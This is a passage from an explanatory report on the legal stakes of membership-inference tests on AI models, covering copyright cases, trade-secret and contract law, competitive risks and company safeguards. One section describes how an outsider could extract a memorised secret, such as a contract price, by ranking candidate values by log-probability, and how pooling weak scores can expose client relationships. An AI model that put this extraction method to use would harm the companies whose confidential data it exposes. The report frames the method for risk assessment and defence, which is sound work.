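Neither ruling is final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI case was under appeal. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the trial judge in London thought the Court of Appeal should consider the meaning of "infringing copy" because no UK court had applied the term to an AI model before. Getty's appeal reached that court in November 2026. The title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests that the appeal will leave some questions open.

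On July 31, 2026, the Munich court went further in a ruling against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that nobody disputed the use of the six songs in training, and that the court again treated memorisation as copying. The order in LG München I (2026) also forbids Suno to copy the works for training in the United States.

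The EU's highest court may bring more consistency. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court does not have to follow this advice. The suggestion concerns a model's output, so a copyright owner would need examples of its answers rather than a membership test.

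### What decided the American cases

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the use of their books. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion after a judge found it had stored more than 7 million pirated books. The parties reached the agreement in 2025, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

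Anthropic's potential liability in this case depended on how it had obtained and stored the books, which a membership test doesn't detect. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, a US exception that permits some copying without a licence. But Anthropic had also downloaded pirated copies and kept them in a central library, and it could be liable for a book in that library even if no model had trained on it. The settlement therefore used lists of downloaded files to identify the eligible books, about 480,000 works in all, which makes the payment roughly $3,000 per work.

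The settlement sets no legal limit on copyright exposure, although Mills calls it a new ceiling. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the theoretical maximum for 480,000 works would have been $72 billion.

Tests on the model played a larger part in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also decided in June 2025, but they helped Meta. The authors' own expert could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. Meta did not deny having downloaded the books. It won mainly because the authors had not presented good enough evidence that the models harmed the market for their work.

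In all these cases, either the company did not dispute the relevant use or its own records provided the evidence. This pattern may partly reflect which disputes reach a ruling, since owners are more likely to sue when they already have documents or admissions. If a company kept no records and denied everything, membership tests would be more important and their error rates would matter much more.

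### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, set similar requirements:

| What the owner has to show | What a positive membership test adds |
|---|---|
| The information was secret and valuable for that reason | Nothing |
| The owner took reasonable steps to protect it | Nothing |
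| The accused company acquired, used or disclosed it improperly | Evidence that the company had the text or something close to it, but not how it got it |

The last requirement also covers a company that received the secret from someone else, if it knew or should have known that that person had obtained or shared it improperly. A company that worked out the same information independently has done nothing wrong.

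A positive test can even suggest a defence, because if the document came from a crawl of a public website, the company can argue that the information was no longer secret. The owner would then have to show that the page was up too briefly, or was too hard to find, for people in the industry to have learned the secret.

The test also applies to a whole text, while the secret may be a single number in it. Suppose a 20-page manual contains one confidential mixing ratio, and the manufacturer has published an edition without the ratio. If a model was trained only on the published edition, the test would probably still identify the confidential manual as training data, because near-copies cause false positives, so the owner would need evidence about the ratio itself.

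Contracts can be easier to enforce because the owner may not have to prove secrecy. If a publisher licenses articles to a company on condition that the company does not train on them, a positive result from a sound membership test is direct evidence of a breach. The publisher still has to rule out other sources, since the company may have collected the same articles from a website that the licence does not cover. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so the publisher cannot use it against a stranger who copied the articles from the licensee.

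### Training a model on one's own secrets

A company that trains a model on its own trade secrets and lets outsiders query the model may weaken the secrets' legal protection. If customers can get a secret by asking ordinary questions, it is hard to argue that the information is still secret or that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. Both laws also generally allow people to study a product they obtained lawfully, although a contract may forbid this.

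Membership inference requires a candidate text, but someone who is missing only one detail can test every possibility. Suppose a rival knows the wording of a supply contract and knows the price is between €4.00 and €4.99, which leaves 100 possible prices. If the service returns log-probabilities for text that a customer supplies, the rival can put each price into the sentence and see which version gets the highest probability. This is the canary rank test, run by an outsider. The true price should rank first if the model has memorized it well. Familiar prices such as €4.99 may also rank high, so the rival would want to compare the results with those of the base model.

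Courts have little experience with this problem, but an older American case, *Compulife v. Newman*, is partly comparable. A company let the public look up life-insurance quotes on its website, and competitors used an automated program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many quotes could be improper even though they were publicly available. A company that lets people query its model may likewise keep some protection, especially against systematic extraction. The case gives less support for protecting a secret that the model reveals in one ordinary answer, since a single public quote had no such protection.

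### What a rival could learn

IBM's AI Risk Atlas warns that membership inference could show competitors how a company trained its model and help them copy the model or tamper with it. For example, a rival might discover that a company had fine-tuned on a particular commercial dataset and buy the same one. That would rarely be enough to reproduce the model, because the rival would still lack the other data and the training settings.

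A positive test could also help a rival judge whether a leaked document is genuine, though the same doubts about forgeries and near-copies apply as with the memo.

Business relationships may be easier to expose. If a company fine-tuned its support model on a client's messages, confirming that those messages were in the training data suggests that the client uses the company's services. A rival would need some of the messages, perhaps from a former employee or a public forum where the client posted the same questions.

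A relationship usually leaves many documents, so the rival can pool weak evidence. Suppose that a test has an AUC of only 0.6 on single messages. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the averages are 0.36 standard deviations apart. By the formula used for the OLMo 2 experiment, and with a well-measured average for comparable non-members, the rival would need

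*n* = [(1.645 + 0.84) / 0.36]² ≈ 48

independent messages to detect the relationship 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. A company could therefore find that its model protects each message fairly well and still reveal who its clients are.

Few incidents have been documented, and the audit of OpenAI's models with O'Reilly books served a publisher's interests rather than a rival's. A company that spied on a competitor this way would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of reports does not prove it never happens. For now, though, the case for a competitive threat rests mainly on laboratory results and plausible scenarios such as these.

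### What a company can do

The most useful protection is a good record of the training data. For each document, the company should record its source, collection date and licence, and which models trained on it. A checksum for each file would let the company check later whether the data included a disputed version. The company should also record the documents it rejected, because this helps to answer false accusations. It should seal all these records at the time of training.

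Such records can also count against a company, as the American cases show, but not keeping them is risky too. The EDPB wants authorities to see the sources of the training data, the measures taken for each source, and reports of who tested the model, when and how. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. That summary describes sources in general terms, so it would rarely settle a dispute about one document.

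Before fine-tuning, the company can set aside a random sample of its documents to serve as non-members in later tests. Ideally, the sample should contain several thousand documents, so that the threshold does not depend on a few of them. If the same person or business appears many times, the company should sample by client or patient rather than by document, because otherwise the held-out documents may closely resemble those used in training. The company should then run the strongest available attacks, with the base model as the reference, and look at the most exposed records as well as the average. It should also pool the scores for each client to find out whether the model reveals relationships.

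If the tests find too much leakage, the company can train for fewer passes over the data or use one of the technical defences described earlier, then test again. If it hosts the model itself, it can also withhold log-probabilities for text that customers supply. This takes little effort and affects few customers.

The most sensitive documents are best left out of training. A company can keep them in a separate database that a model searches when an authorised person asks a question. Deleting a document from the database removes it from future answers without retraining. The company can also decide who may see each file, but it needs to enforce those permissions strictly, because a model that retrieves a document for the wrong person can reveal all of it.
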